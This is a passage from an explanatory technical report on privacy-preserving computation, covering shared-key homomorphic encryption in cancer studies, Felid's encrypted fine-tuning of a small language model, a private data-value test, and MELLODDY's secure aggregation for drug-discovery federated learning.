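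The data owners then encrypt their records and send them to a computing party, which can be one of the owners. To read a result, each key holder multiplies the ciphertext's first number by its own share of the key. Hospital A returns 65,632 and Hospital B returns 73,620. Added to 63,251, these make 202,503, which is 2,503 modulo 100,000. With only A's contribution, the sum is 28,883 modulo 100,000, which does not reveal the result. Each holder also adds noise about a million times larger than the noise already in the ciphertext, because exact contributions would help an attacker work out the holder's key share.

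### Refreshing a ciphertext

One training step in the cancer study uses 14 levels: eight for the sigmoid, four for two matrix multiplications, one for a final rescaling and one for bootstrapping. A hundred steps would need 1,400 levels, far more than a ciphertext of practical size can have, so the study uses bootstrapping to restore used levels.

A computer with no help from the key holders first treats the old ciphertext as if it had a much larger modulus. Decryption would then give 2,503 plus an unknown multiple of 100,000. Removing that multiple requires finding a remainder, which additions and multiplications can't do directly. The computer uses a sine wave instead, because a sine repeats at regular intervals as remainders do, and approximates the sine with a high-degree polynomial. These steps all run on encrypted data and use up many of the levels just gained. According to *ReBoot*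 (2025), bootstrapping can take up to 86 per cent of the time of an encrypted training step.

Key holders can refresh a ciphertext together with much less work. Hospital A adds its contribution to b and keeps the result, 28,883. Hospital B keeps its contribution, 73,620, and the two numbers are secret shares of 2,503. If the hospitals read anything above 50,000 as negative, B's share becomes −26,380, and the shares add up to exactly 2,503. Each hospital encrypts its share under the public key with the full modulus, and the computing party adds the two ciphertexts. The result is a fresh encryption of 2,503, a number neither hospital has seen. If the shares are near the ends of the range, where one could wrap around, the hospitals first shift both by half the modulus.

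Geva and colleagues devised this two-party version of the joint refresh, which sends only one ciphertext over the network each time. For larger groups, they improved an older protocol in which the parties hide the message behind random masks. They report a gain of a hundredfold or more over ordinary bootstrapping. In their setting, one ordinary bootstrapping would have taken at least 24 seconds, while a whole training step with a joint refresh took about five.

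Graphics processors have since removed much of this advantage, so parties with good GPUs now have little reason to refresh together for speed. *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (Agulló-Domingo, Pascoe and colleagues, 2026) reports refreshing 16,384 numbers in 4.82 milliseconds on one GPU, though only to about two decimal digits and with one level left. It also reports that a rival system takes 14.5 milliseconds on one GPU, keeps about six digits and leaves 18 levels. A message between distant hospitals can easily take longer than either. On a consumer GPU, *FIDESlib* (2025) ran a step of logistic regression with bootstrapping in 169 milliseconds, compared with 7.2 seconds on 24 processor threads. Training neural networks on encrypted data has become feasible as well. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (2026) reports ten passes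 over 4,800 images of digits in 49 minutes, with 90.35 per cent accuracy against 90.41 without encryption.

### Turning the sigmoid into a polynomial

CKKS supports only addition and multiplication, so it can evaluate only polynomials. SecureML's three-piece linear approximation of the sigmoid does not work here because choosing the right piece requires a comparison. A polynomial can approximate the sigmoid closely, but only over a chosen interval.

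Han and colleagues, whose 2019 system trained on data encrypted under a single key, approximated the sigmoid with a polynomial of degree 3 fitted on the interval from −8 to 8. The best-fitting cubic on that interval gives about −3.6 at u = 16, where the sigmoid is almost exactly 1, so a few records with large inputs can ruin training. Geva and colleagues looked for a safe choice by testing 144 combinations of degree and interval on American infant mortality records, with 37,265 rows for training. Training converged in 79 of them, diverged in 52 and never settled in the other 13. The lowest degree that matched standard software was 32, on the interval from −32 to 32.

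A higher-degree polynomial uses more levels, but the number of levels grows more slowly than the degree because repeated squaring reaches high powers quickly. Han's system could run five steps between bootstrappings, while the cancer study had to bootstrap after every step. It used a polynomial of degree 64 on the interval from −4 to 4.

Geva and colleagues could check their choice of interval and degree for the polynomial approximation because they also had the unencrypted records and ran the same analysis on them. Parties whose data are actually secret can't do this, so they have to allow for the worst case with a wide interval and a high degree, which takes more computing time. They also have to fix the number of training steps in advance, because stopping when the model no longer changes, as ordinary software does, would reveal something about the data. Geva and colleagues used a training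 method with no learning rate to tune, since tuning usually means several trial runs on the data.

### What the study measured

The first test was survival analysis. A Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the share of patients still alive at each time t after treatment:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ / nⱼ), taken over all times tⱼ up to t,

where dⱼ is the number of deaths at time tⱼ and nⱼ the number of patients still under observation just before it. The Tel Aviv data covered 623 colorectal-cancer patients who took the drug oxaliplatin, some of them with cannabis. The encrypted calculation took about three minutes, and its curves differed from the ordinary ones by less than 5 × 10⁻⁸. Geva and colleagues compare this with roughly ten hours for a statistician to anonymise and analyse the raw data. Most of those ten hours are human work, and the encrypted route also needs people to clean and prepare the records,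 so the comparison flatters the software.

The kidney-cancer data came from two trials that compared the immunotherapy nivolumab with an older drug in 1,006 patients. The study split the data between two imaginary owners, one with each patient's age, sex, treatment and tumour mutation and the other with the outcomes. Once incomplete rows were removed, the owners had records for 985 and 979 patients, with 958 in common. To find the matches, each owner scrambles its patient numbers with a secret key and passes them to the other owner, who scrambles them again. The order of scrambling doesn't matter, so a patient in both sets ends up with the same code in each. The computing party learns how many patients match but not who they are. A large quantum computer could break the cipher used for matching but, as far as anyone knows, not CKKS, which is used for the rest.

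Survival analysis on the matched patients took at most a minute and a half and reproduced the known benefit of nivolumab. The team then trained a logistic regression to predict from age, sex and treatment whether a patient's tumour would respond. The 100 training steps took 500 seconds on 16 processor threads, including about 30 seconds to make the keys. Standard software fits a model this small in a fraction of a second. The team reports agreement with standard software to at least six decimal digits, but the preprint's detailed results for treatment are an exact copy of those for sex, evidently by mistake, so the printed figures support the claim for only three of the four coefficients. All the machines were on one local network, but distance would have added little time because the run needed only about a hundred exchanges, whereas it added more than half an hour to SecureML's linear regression.

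Three input variables make a very easy test, so Geva and colleagues also timed training on simulated data with 256 variables, using a 72-thread server. A training step took about 60 seconds for datasets of 16,384 to 262,144 records, 98 seconds for 524,288 and 187 seconds for about a million. The table compares one of these runs with earlier work that they cite.

| Task | Method | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
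| Logistic regression | Single key (Han and colleagues) | 422,108 records, 200 variables | About 17 hours |
| Logistic regression | Shared key (Geva and colleagues) | 524,288 simulated records, 256 variables | 98 seconds per step, or 2.7 hours for 100 steps |
| Search for disease genes | MPC (Cho and colleagues, 2018) | 100,000 people, 500,000 genetic variants | About 37 hours |
| Search for disease genes | Homomorphic encryption (Blatt and colleagues, 2020) | 100,000 people, 500,000 genetic variants | Under 6 hours |

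The machines and methods differ from row to row, so the ratios are only rough. All four people who wrote the homomorphic gene study also co-wrote the cancer paper, so the comparison with MPC comes from researchers with a stake in the homomorphic method.

### Earlier shared-key systems, and hospitals since

The cancer study built on FAMHE, a system from Lausanne that Froelicher, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues (2021) presented in *Truly privacy-preserving federated analytics for precision medicine with multiparty homomorphic encryption*. Each hospital computes on its own unencrypted records and encrypts only the intermediate results. The hospitals add these up under the shared key and continue from the encrypted total. FAMHE reproduced the survival curves of a study of 1,662 cancer patients in under 12 seconds, even with the data spread over 96 parties. With 12 parties, it searched four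 million genetic variants in 1,857 people with HIV in less than an hour. When the parties analysed their patients separately and combined only the summary statistics, the same search produced many associations that were probably false.

POSEIDON, published the same year by Sav and colleagues from the same group, extended the approach to neural networks. The parameters stay encrypted from one round to the next, so the parties never see each other's updates or the combined model during training. With the MNIST images divided among ten parties, POSEIDON trained a three-layer network in under two hours. Geva and colleagues took their refresh protocol for larger groups from POSEIDON.

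Froelicher and colleagues also split published data to imitate separate hospitals, and named a joint analysis of data that could not otherwise be combined as an important next step. Later tests have come closer. In Singapore, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed data from two real groups of heart patients and volunteers in *Secure bioinformatics* to see how well genetic scores predict high blood pressure. They used CKKS under a shared key for sums and products, and converted the data to MPC shares for divisions. Results agreed with ordinary analysis to more than 99.9 per cent, but the computers were all on one local test network.

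Hospitals have begun to install such software. *A new cryptography framework for secure genomic studies* (2025), an announcement from EPFL, the Lausanne university where FAMHE began, reports that all five Swiss university hospitals have the group's newer system for gene studies. Its spin-off, Tune Insight, was also installing the system in several Italian hospitals. The announcement describes tests on five datasets, one of them with 410,000 people, but mentions no study that the Swiss hospitals had run with the system. BioAlps' *Tune Insight and Softway Medical Partner to Accelerate Medical Research in Europe* (February 2026) announced Tune Insight's partnership with a French supplier of hospital software.

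Duality's platform has also been used in a real collaboration between two countries, but without a shared key. In *Using Privacy Enhancing Technologies to Enable International Data Sharing* (2025), the UK's Government Digital Service describes a pilot in which English and American cancer registries study very rare childhood tumours. Each registry runs the query on its own records, and a hardware enclave adds up the two results. The English registry completed its data-protection and security checks in about two months, while international projects usually take over a year. This is the best evidence so far that this kind of technology can speed up approval, but it applies to enclaves and added noise rather than to encryption under a shared key.

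### What a key holder can refuse

A hospital that hands over records normally relies on a contract to limit their use, and it can only sue after a breach. A hospital that holds a share of the key can refuse to decrypt the result, and then nobody can read it. If the parties refresh ciphertexts together, it can also stop the training at any step by refusing to take part.

Key holders can veto decryption, and they need not be the data owners. Geva and colleagues let the parties choose the key holders and require only that there be at least two. A hospital that contributes records but holds no share of the key depends on the key holders to refuse decryption on its behalf. For data governance, the list of key holders is therefore as important as the list of data owners, and the parties have to settle it before encrypting any data.

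Giving every hospital a veto also means that one with a broken server holds up the whole group, and if it loses its share for good, the encrypted model is lost too. The alternative is a threshold, as with secret shares, where a set number of hospitals can decrypt together. *HE-OFT* (2026) calls this a quorum. With a quorum of three out of five, any three hospitals can decrypt over the objections of the other two. Those three could also secretly read any ciphertext they obtain. This matters more in the layout of Geva and colleagues, where the owners send all their encrypted records to the computing party, than in FAMHE, where only encrypted totals and partial results leave each site.

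Key holders can't see what they are decrypting. In the toy example, Hospital B receives 41,236 and returns 73,620, and it would do the same whether the message was a final coefficient or one patient's age. It has to trust the computing party about what the ciphertext contains. Geva and colleagues prove security only against honest-but-curious participants, so their guarantee does not cover a computing party that swaps in a different ciphertext. Key holders don't necessarily see the result either. In FAMHE, they convert it from the shared key to the key of the researcher who asked for it, and only that researcher can read it.

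Even when every party is honest, the hospitals have to decide exactly what to release. *A multiparty homomorphic encryption approach to confidential federated Kaplan–Meier survival analysis* (Veeraragavan, Boudko and Nygård, 2026), by researchers at or working with the Cancer Registry of Norway, studies this problem for survival curves. If the parties publish the total numbers of deaths and of patients at each time, any hospital can subtract its own figures to get the others' combined figures, as in the three hospitals' sum. With only two hospitals, each gets the other's whole table. The Norwegian design gives the key to a small committee and publishes only the finished curve. In tests on 60,000 synthetic patients spread over 500 sites, the curve matched an ordinary analysis almost exactly.

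The curve reveals the ratio dⱼ / nⱼ at each step but not the two counts, so simple subtraction no longer works. The ratio can still narrow the counts down. If it is exactly 1/37, the number of patients under observation was 37 or a multiple of it, and for a rare cancer 37 may be the only plausible number. Rounding the published curve would make the counts harder to infer, and the committee has to insist on it before decrypting because it can't take back a published curve.

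## Felid, which fine-tunes a language model on encrypted text

The cancer study fitted four numbers to encrypted records. Felid applies the same encryption scheme, CKKS, to a small language model, so that an organisation can adapt the model to its own confidential text on a computer it does not trust. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Chinese payments company Ant Group, describe the system in *FELID*. Ant Group helped fund the research. Felid keeps the model design that Rho, Kim and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* and speeds up the encrypted calculation.

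In Felid, one client owns the text and the key, and one server has a pretrained language model. The model's first step is to look up each token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a table that turns it into a list of 768 numbers. The client does this step with its own copy of the table, then encrypts the numbers and sends them to the server. The server computes the predictions, the loss and the changes to the parameters in encrypted form, without help from the client. Afterwards the client can send encrypted questions and decrypt the answers.

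Neither side ends up with a complete tuned model. The server has the original parameters and encrypted changes that it can't read, while the client has the key but not the model. The guarantee assumes an honest-but-curious server, meaning one that follows the protocol but may try to learn from the data it handles. If the server's operator skipped half the training steps to save money, the client would notice only that the model performed poorly.

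### Changing the model to suit encryption

Rho and colleagues fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small add-on. Suppose X holds the encrypted numbers for a text and W is one of the model's parameter tables, with 768 rows and 768 columns. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all 589,824 numbers in W. The changes depend on the private text, so they have to stay encrypted. Multiplying X by an encrypted table of this size took 1.26 seconds, compared with 0.28 seconds for a readable one. LoRA writes the change to W as the product of two thin tables, A with two columns and B with two rows, which have only 3,072 numbers between them. The server computes

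X(W + AB) = XW + (XA)B,

so the large table W stays readable and only A and B are encrypted. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) also combines the two techniques.

LoRA saves even more time in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The usual optimizer divides by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. CKKS can only approximate the division and square root with long polynomials, and usually has to bootstrap every ciphertext that holds parameters. LoRA reduces the number of these ciphertexts from 368 in full fine-tuning to 15, which cut the optimizer's time per step from 253 seconds to 10.

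Softmax was another obstacle. For each token, the model calculates how much attention to pay to every other token. It gives every token two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and scores how well one token's query matches each of the keys. Softmax turns the scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. This requires a division, and software normally also finds the largest score and subtracts it first, to keep the exponentials from overflowing. Rho and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel instead, which depends on the distance between the query q and the key k:

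weight = exp(−‖q − k‖² / (2√n)),

where ‖q − k‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists and n is a fixed number that depends on the model's width. The exponent is never positive, so the weight always lies between 0 and 1 and needs no division. The exponential itself is approximated by (1 + x/2ᵏ) raised to the power 2ᵏ, which takes only k squarings. With x = −1 and k = 4, this gives 0.9375¹⁶, or 0.356, and the true value is 0.368. Rho and colleagues use k = 14. Their kernel took 1.4 seconds where softmax took 9.

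Together, the two changes cut a training step on one 128-token text from 424 seconds to 61 on a single RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. LoRA alone cut it to 77 seconds.

A model pretrained with softmax does not work well when softmax is replaced with a different formula. Zhang and colleagues therefore train it for another 500,000 steps on unencrypted text, with the original model as a teacher, before they fine-tune it under encryption. They also tried a second kernel, the Epanechnikov, which gives a weight of exactly zero to any key beyond a certain distance.

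### Packing sixteen texts together

A ciphertext in Felid holds 32,768 numbers. A text of 128 tokens has 128 × 768 = 98,304 numbers, which fill three ciphertexts, each with 256 of the 768 columns. To multiply the text by a parameter table, the server computes weighted sums of these columns. When the columns are in the same ciphertext, the server must first align them by shifting the numbers, and each shift, called a rotation, includes a slow step called key switching.

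Felid interleaves 16 texts. Each ciphertext holds only 16 columns of each text, but it covers all 16 texts, so the batch still takes 48 ciphertexts. Most of the columns that the server has to add are now in different ciphertexts, so it can add them directly. For the multiplication by readable parameters in one layer's attention step, the number of key switchings falls from 102,480 to 480.

Zhang and colleagues report up to 30 times fewer key switchings over a whole training step. But their counts for one layer's attention and the final classification step add up to less than a fivefold saving, because computing the kernel takes 16 per cent more key switchings than before. They accept the increase because the new method uses three levels instead of seven, so it needs fewer bootstrappings.

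Felid also uses bootstrapping to apply the network's activation function, such as ReLU. Bootstrapping already passes every number through a sine wave and then a polynomial, so changing the polynomial adds the activation function with almost no extra computation. The number of bootstrappings per training step drops from 2,300 to 919. The table gives the time in seconds for one step on 16 texts, with both methods run on the same GPU and software.

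| Part of the step | Earlier method | Felid |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix calculations | 3,806 | 232 |
| Other non-linear functions | 338 | 11 |
| Bootstrapping | 1,063 | 388 |
| Optimizer | 31 | 20 |
| Total | 5,238 | 651 |

Larger batches reduce the time per text only a little further, from 45 seconds in a batch of 4 to 37 in a batch of 64, because the amount of bootstrapping grows almost in proportion to the number of texts.

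### What 650 seconds pays for

The 650 seconds is the time for one parameter update on a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. One of the test tasks, MRPC, has 3,668 training examples, or about 230 batches of 16. Zhang and colleagues trained for five passes over the data, so a run needs about 1,150 updates. At 651 seconds each, these would take about 8.7 days.

The eightfold speedup is a fair measure of the new algorithms, but it overstates what a user would gain. Rho and colleagues ran their system with a proprietary software library that performs rotations almost six times as fast on an RTX 4090 as Felid's open-source library does on the more expensive H200. By their timings, 16 texts would take 16 × 50.7 + 10.3 = 822 seconds on the RTX 4090, and Felid took only about a fifth less time on the H200. Felid's algorithms would presumably run much faster with the proprietary library.

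The tests use a two-layer model that follows the design of BERT, a language model from 2018. The accuracy results are for the Gaussian kernel, and higher is better in every row.

| Task and measure | Softmax, all parameters trained, unencrypted | Kernel and LoRA, unencrypted | Kernel and LoRA, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? (F1 score) | 0.833 | 0.830 | 0.826 |
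| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? (accuracy) | 0.588 | 0.603 | 0.596 |
| STS-B: how similar are two sentences? (correlation) | 0.842 | 0.818 | 0.816 |

Encryption lowers scores by less than one percentage point here. But two of the tasks, MRPC and RTE, are weak tests of whether the model learned anything. About two thirds of the MRPC pairs mean the same, so a program that always answered yes would score about 0.81, and random guessing would get about half of RTE right. STS-B is the more convincing test, but with the Epanechnikov kernel, encryption lowered its correlation from 0.827 to 0.782. Rho and colleagues also tested sentences from film reviews, where encryption lowered accuracy from 85.7 to 81.9 per cent. One pass over those sentences took 130 hours on eight GPUs.

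The speed of unencrypted training can only be estimated from the 500,000 preparatory steps, which took 30 to 60 minutes, or 3.6 to 7.2 milliseconds each. If their batches were similar in size to the encrypted ones, an encrypted step is 90,000 to 180,000 times slower. VeilTune, which keeps both parties online throughout, was at least 100 times slower than unencrypted training.

Current models are also far larger than Felid's two layers, which have about 14 million parameters. Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model from 2024, has 8 billion, about 570 times as many. If the time grew in proportion, one update would take 570 × 651 seconds, or 4.3 days. But bootstrapping depends on how many numbers pass through the layers, which grows more slowly than the parameter count. Llama has 16 times as many layers, and the lists of numbers passing through them are 5.3 times as long, which gives a factor of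 85 and about 15 hours per update. For a model with a trillion parameters, a size that open models have already reached, scaling by parameter count gives about a year and a half per update on one GPU.

### Encrypted inference and faster hardware

Inference on encrypted questions is also slow. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) report that Llama-3-8B takes just under 100 seconds on a GPU to produce each token, so a 200-token answer could take five and a half hours. On ordinary processors, their system was 49 and 67 times faster than two other recent ones, partly because it stores encrypted results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. In their tutorial *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) judge that existing systems "remain far from practical deployment" and note that hardware enclaves already have commercial users because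 they are easier to deploy.

Companies such as Cornami are developing processors specifically for homomorphic encryption. Such a chip would have to speed up Felid's matrix calculations as well as its bootstrapping, because a step would still take 263 seconds if bootstrapping were instantaneous. Better GPU software could provide much of the gain in bootstrapping without a new chip. Felid's library takes about 400 milliseconds per bootstrapping, while the fastest GPU systems described earlier take 15 or less, although they do not apply an activation function at the same time. Even if a chip ran every part of Felid a thousand times faster, Felid would still be roughly a hundred times slower than unencrypted training.

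### What joint training would still need

Felid has only one client, so it protects a bank that rents a GPU but does not let several banks train together. The shared key from the cancer study could partly solve this, because the server does the same arithmetic however the key was made. Bootstrapping would need adjusting, since a key that is the sum of several shares is larger than a single key and requires a longer polynomial. Felid also packs 16 texts into the same ciphertexts. If the texts came from different hospitals, each hospital could encrypt its own numbers with zeros in the other places, and the server could add the ciphertexts. Zhang and colleagues did not test any of this.

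The parties would also have to agree on who may decrypt the trained add-on. If they leave it encrypted, the key holders have to take part in producing every answer. If they decrypt it, anyone with a copy can try membership inference, and Felid does not provide differential privacy.

Choosing the training settings is another problem. Rho and colleagues chose theirs in trial runs on unencrypted data, which parties that must keep their records secret can't do. The best learning rate for one task was 125 times that for another.

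Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2026), from the University of Maryland and J.P. Morgan, tackle the settings and differential privacy together in *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, though for simpler models. They observe that training with a polynomial in place of the true function is the same as ordinary training on a slightly different loss, g, instead of the true loss f. Suppose that f and g never differ by more than α, and their gradients never by more than ζ. With a suitable learning rate, the trained parameters θ satisfy

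f(θ) − f(best) ≤ 2α + (ρ + ζ)² / (2μ),

where μ measures how sharply f curves and ρ shrinks as training goes on (four times as many steps halve it). Longer training cannot reduce α or ζ, so the remaining error depends on how good the polynomial is.

The bound holds only while the inputs stay within the polynomial's interval, and a server working on encrypted data can't check whether they do. Zhou and colleagues add to the loss a penalty that rises steeply as the parameters approach a preset size. This limits how large the predictions can become, so the parties can choose a safe interval and learning rate without seeing the data.

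The same limit reduces the computation needed for differential privacy. The usual method caps each record's gradient, which under encryption requires a comparison, a square root and a division, bringing a step to 24 levels. An approximate cap can also fail unnoticed, which would invalidate the privacy guarantee. The penalty already gives each record's influence a known maximum, and a step uses nine levels. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to tell handwritten 3s from 8s with ε = 1 and about 100 records per step. A step took 350 seconds on 50 processor threads, compared with 1,814 seconds with capping, and accuracy was about 94 per cent either way. Adding noise only to the finished model gave 74 per cent accuracy.

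Their proofs cover convex losses, where any local minimum is also the lowest point overall. Logistic regression has such a loss, but neural networks like Felid's do not. For several data owners, they only sketch an extension in which every owner adds its own noise, so the total noise grows with the number of owners.

### Testing a partner's data before committing

Before spending months negotiating joint training, a company would like to know whether the other side's data would improve its model. Asghar, Lu and colleagues (2025) designed a test for two parties in *Practical, Private Assurance of the Value of Collaboration via Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. In their example, two antivirus companies each have a collection of malicious programs. The programs are easy to obtain, but experts have to label each one by type, and the labels are the valuable part. Company A has a model and a set of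 recent, carefully labelled programs for testing it. Company B says its data would improve the model.

B sends A its programs with encrypted labels. A trains on both collections and can do almost all the computation on unencrypted data, because the labels are used only at the network's last layer. The gradient there includes a sum of labels multiplied by numbers A already knows, which A can easily compute while the labels stay encrypted. To give B's labels differential privacy, A adds noise that B supplied in encrypted form. A then masks the sum with a random number and sends it to B. B decrypts the masked sum and returns it, and A removes the mask and continues training. At the end, A tests the new model, and both companies learn whether it beats A's old one.

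A also keeps the noisy model, so B has to add enough noise that A still has a reason to want the full data. On a set of 16,680 Android programs, A's model reached 85.7 per cent accuracy with 1 per cent of the data, and a model trained openly on the combined data reached 94.7 per cent. With ε at 0.5 the protocol reached 88.6 per cent, which shows A that B's data helps but leaves more to gain from the full data. Asghar and colleagues give inconsistent times for this run, from about three hours to three and a half days on a desktop computer, but even the longest is short compared with a contract negotiation.

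The test also gives some protection against worthless data. If B made up its labels without regard to the truth, and A's test set has m programs, half of each kind, the chance that B's data appear to improve accuracy by δ or more is at most exp(−2mδ²). For 1,000 test programs and an improvement of five percentage points, this bound is 0.7 per cent. The result covers only two-way classification, and it can fail if A's own data contain few programs of one kind. Even random labels can then improve A's model, because they make it guess that kind more often.

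Asghar and colleagues assume that both companies are honest-but-curious. They argue that B would gain little by using better labels in the test than in the data it later delivers, since A could repeat the test on that data. A could cheat by misreporting how many of B's programs are in a batch, which would leave B's labels with too little noise. The protocol also requires B to share everything except the labels, which suits antivirus companies but rules out most hospitals, because they would have to share patients' records in readable form.

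## MELLODDY and its successor, in which drug companies trained models together

A drug company could not use Asghar and colleagues' test, because the company has to hide its compounds as well as the labels. Most of the molecules in its library have no patent yet, and a rival that learned which ones it was studying could work out its plans. Even so, ten drug companies, including Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, trained models together from 2019 to 2022 in a project called MELLODDY. The Innovative Medicines Initiative, a joint programme of the EU and the European drug industry, funded the project.

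In *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) give an insiders' account of how the project worked. They came from the organisations that took part, including Owkin, the Paris company whose software ran the training.

### What the companies contributed

An assay is a laboratory test of what a compound does, such as whether it blocks a particular protein. MELLODDY's models learned to predict assay results from a compound's structure, which helps chemists decide what to make and test next. The companies contributed about 100 million measurements, covering some 20 million compounds and over 40,000 assays. A table of these measurements, with a row for each compound and a column for each assay, would have only about one cell in 8,000 filled. The companies also added about two billion cruder measurements as extra training data, most of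 them from screening at a single concentration.

Nobody could inspect the combined table, so the companies agreed on a manual for preparing the data, and each ran the same software on its own premises. The software checked for implausible values, dropped assays with too few measurements and turned each compound into a fingerprint, a list of zeros and ones that records which chemical fragments the molecule contains. Each company then removed the original structures and the names of its assays. On the training platform, each assay appeared only as a column number, and only its owner could look up what the number meant. This made the data consistent as long as every company followed the manual, but no company could check whether the other nine had.

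### A shared trunk and private heads

Companies that study the same protein usually test it in different ways, so MELLODDY treated every assay as a separate prediction task. The companies therefore had few tasks in common, and they wanted to keep their tasks private.

The model has two parts. The trunk turns the fingerprint x into a shorter list of numbers h, and the head turns h into one prediction for each assay:

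h = σ(W₀x), ŷ = Wh,

where W₀ holds the trunk's parameters, W the head's, and σ is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU. All ten companies trained one trunk, which could learn what makes molecules behave alike from everyone's compounds. Each company trained its own head on its own assays and never sent it anywhere. At the end, each had the common trunk with its private head on top, and could predict the results of its own assays but nobody else's. The platform also allowed a shared head for assays that several companies had in common, such as the standard safety panels that they buy from outside laboratories.

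In each training step, every company ran a batch of its own compounds through the model and computed gradients for the trunk and the head. Each company used the head's gradient immediately and sent only the trunk's gradient to the aggregator, which Owkin operated. The aggregator added up the ten gradients and returned the total. By default each data point counted equally, so companies with more data had more influence on the trunk. The partners also tried giving the companies more equal influence, but the resulting models were worse.

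### What one company's update gives away

The trunk's gradient reveals a lot about the batch that produced it. For a single compound, the gradient of W₀ is a table with one column for each chemical fragment, and a column is zero if the compound lacks that fragment. Fingerprints are mostly zeros, so many columns are still zero for a whole batch. Someone who sees one company's gradient can test whether a certain compound was in the batch by checking the columns for its fragments. If any of them is zero, the compound was almost certainly absent; otherwise, it may well have been there.

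This is a simple form of membership inference, and better attacks exist. In a risk study for the project, an attack on a single company's update was right more than 90 per cent of the time. Oldenhof and colleagues gave this risk their highest severity rating because knowing which compounds a competitor uses may reveal that competitor's business strategy. They concluded that the aggregator must never see an individual update.

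Training entirely under MPC or homomorphic encryption would have hidden the updates and the combined trunk, but Oldenhof and colleagues judged both methods impractical for so much data. MELLODDY's computing bill for the third year was $1.189 million. Pencil, described earlier, was roughly a hundred times slower than ordinary training even on small image networks, and that slowdown would have taken the bill past $100 million. The secret-shared drug study by Hie, Cho and Berger finished within days, but it used about a million interactions, and MELLODDY had a hundred times as many in its main tasks alone.

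Differential privacy requires little computation, but Oldenhof and colleagues report that the noise it adds made the models unacceptably inaccurate. The project's results later showed that joint training improved the models by only a few per cent, so a modest loss of accuracy from noise would have left the companies no better off than if they had trained alone.

### Masks that cancel

The companies chose secure aggregation, which masks each update with random numbers that cancel out when the updates are added. MELLODDY's version adapts a protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in 2017. The following example uses three companies and one gradient entry, with all calculations modulo 1000, as in the three hospitals' sum.

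Companies A, B and C have the values 12, −5 and 20. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one company adds to its value and the other subtracts. All three also add an agreed mask, 401, which the aggregator doesn't know.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own value | 12 | −5 | 20 | 27 |
| Mask shared by A and B | +314 | −314 | | 0 |
| Mask shared by A and C | +720 | | −720 | 0 |
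| Mask shared by B and C | | +555 | −555 | 0 |
| Common mask | +401 | +401 | +401 | 203 |
| Sent to the aggregator | 447 | 637 | 146 | 230 |

The aggregator receives 447, 637 and 146, adds them modulo 1000 and returns 230. Each company knows that the common mask was added three times, for a total of 1,203, or 203 modulo 1000. It subtracts 203 from 230 and gets 27, the true total.

The pairwise masks protect the companies from each other as well as from the aggregator. If Company A colluded with the aggregator, it could remove the masks it knows from B's message, leaving −5 + 555. Only B and C know the 555, so A would learn nothing about B's individual value. The common mask hides the total, 27, from the aggregator, which could otherwise read it in every round and run membership inference on it. This protection is weaker because any one company could reveal the common mask.

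As in SecureML, each mask can be used only once, so the companies need new ones for every entry in every round. Generating a mask for one number takes little computation, but generating them for a large model takes a lot. The many zero entries need masks too, because a company that skipped them would show the aggregator which fragments its compounds lacked. MELLODDY reduced the work by having all the companies use a common secret seed to pick the same random subset of entries in each round and send only those. The other parameters stayed unchanged until a later round.

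Google designed its protocol for mobile phones, which often drop out halfway. If Company C's message never arrives, the masks it shared with A and B don't cancel. The other two messages add up to 84, and removing two common masks leaves 282 instead of the true sum, 7. In Google's version, every phone gives the others secret shares of its masks, so they can rebuild the masks of any phone that drops out and finish the sum. MELLODDY left this step out and required all ten companies to stay connected throughout every run, both to save computation and for security.

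### What the masks leave open

Every company sees the combined update and the trunk, and can run membership inference on both. Suppose Company A suspects that a rival is also studying one of its compounds. If the test on the combined update comes back positive, A learns that one of the other nine companies has probably used the compound, although the masks hide which one. Even without the name, A learns that it probably has a competitor.

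Suppose Company C leaves the project. A's test was positive in every round while C took part and is negative in every round afterwards, so A can conclude that the compound was C's. A company that joins partway through exposes itself in the same way. The ten companies therefore all had to take part in every round. Rebuilding the masks of a company that dropped out would have been dangerous for the same reason, because the others would then have seen a total without its contribution.

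Cryptography can't stop anyone from comparing two totals that they are entitled to see. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a legal remedy, such as a rule that companies may join or leave only in groups. If three leave together, A can trace the compound to the three as a group but not to any one of them. They do not report that the MELLODDY contract contained such a rule. They judged the remaining risks acceptable.

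The final model has the same weakness, because secure aggregation gives only input privacy. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes an attack that measures how closely a donor's data fit the patterns in released medical results. It works because donors whose data went into the results tend to fit better than others.

The risk analysis covers only honest-but-curious participants. Oldenhof and colleagues argue that a company has no real incentive to sabotage the training, because corrupted data can hurt its own model more than the others'. This is reasonable for a company that wants the model, but less convincing for one that mainly wants to keep it from its rivals, and the masks would make a saboteur very hard to identify. A dishonest aggregator could also try to get round the masks, and the project audited the code to counter this.

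### What the companies gained

Each company compared the joint model with one it had trained on its own data alone, using assay results that neither model had seen. Oldenhof and colleagues express the gain as a share of the possible improvement, where 0 is the company's own model and 100 per cent is a perfect one.

| What the model does | Measure | Typical gain, as a share of the possible improvement |
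|---|---|---|
| Sorts compounds into active and inactive | Area under the precision–recall curve | 4% |
| Estimates how active a compound is | R², the share of variation the model explains | 2% |
| Makes confident predictions for new kinds of molecule | Conformal efficiency | 10% |

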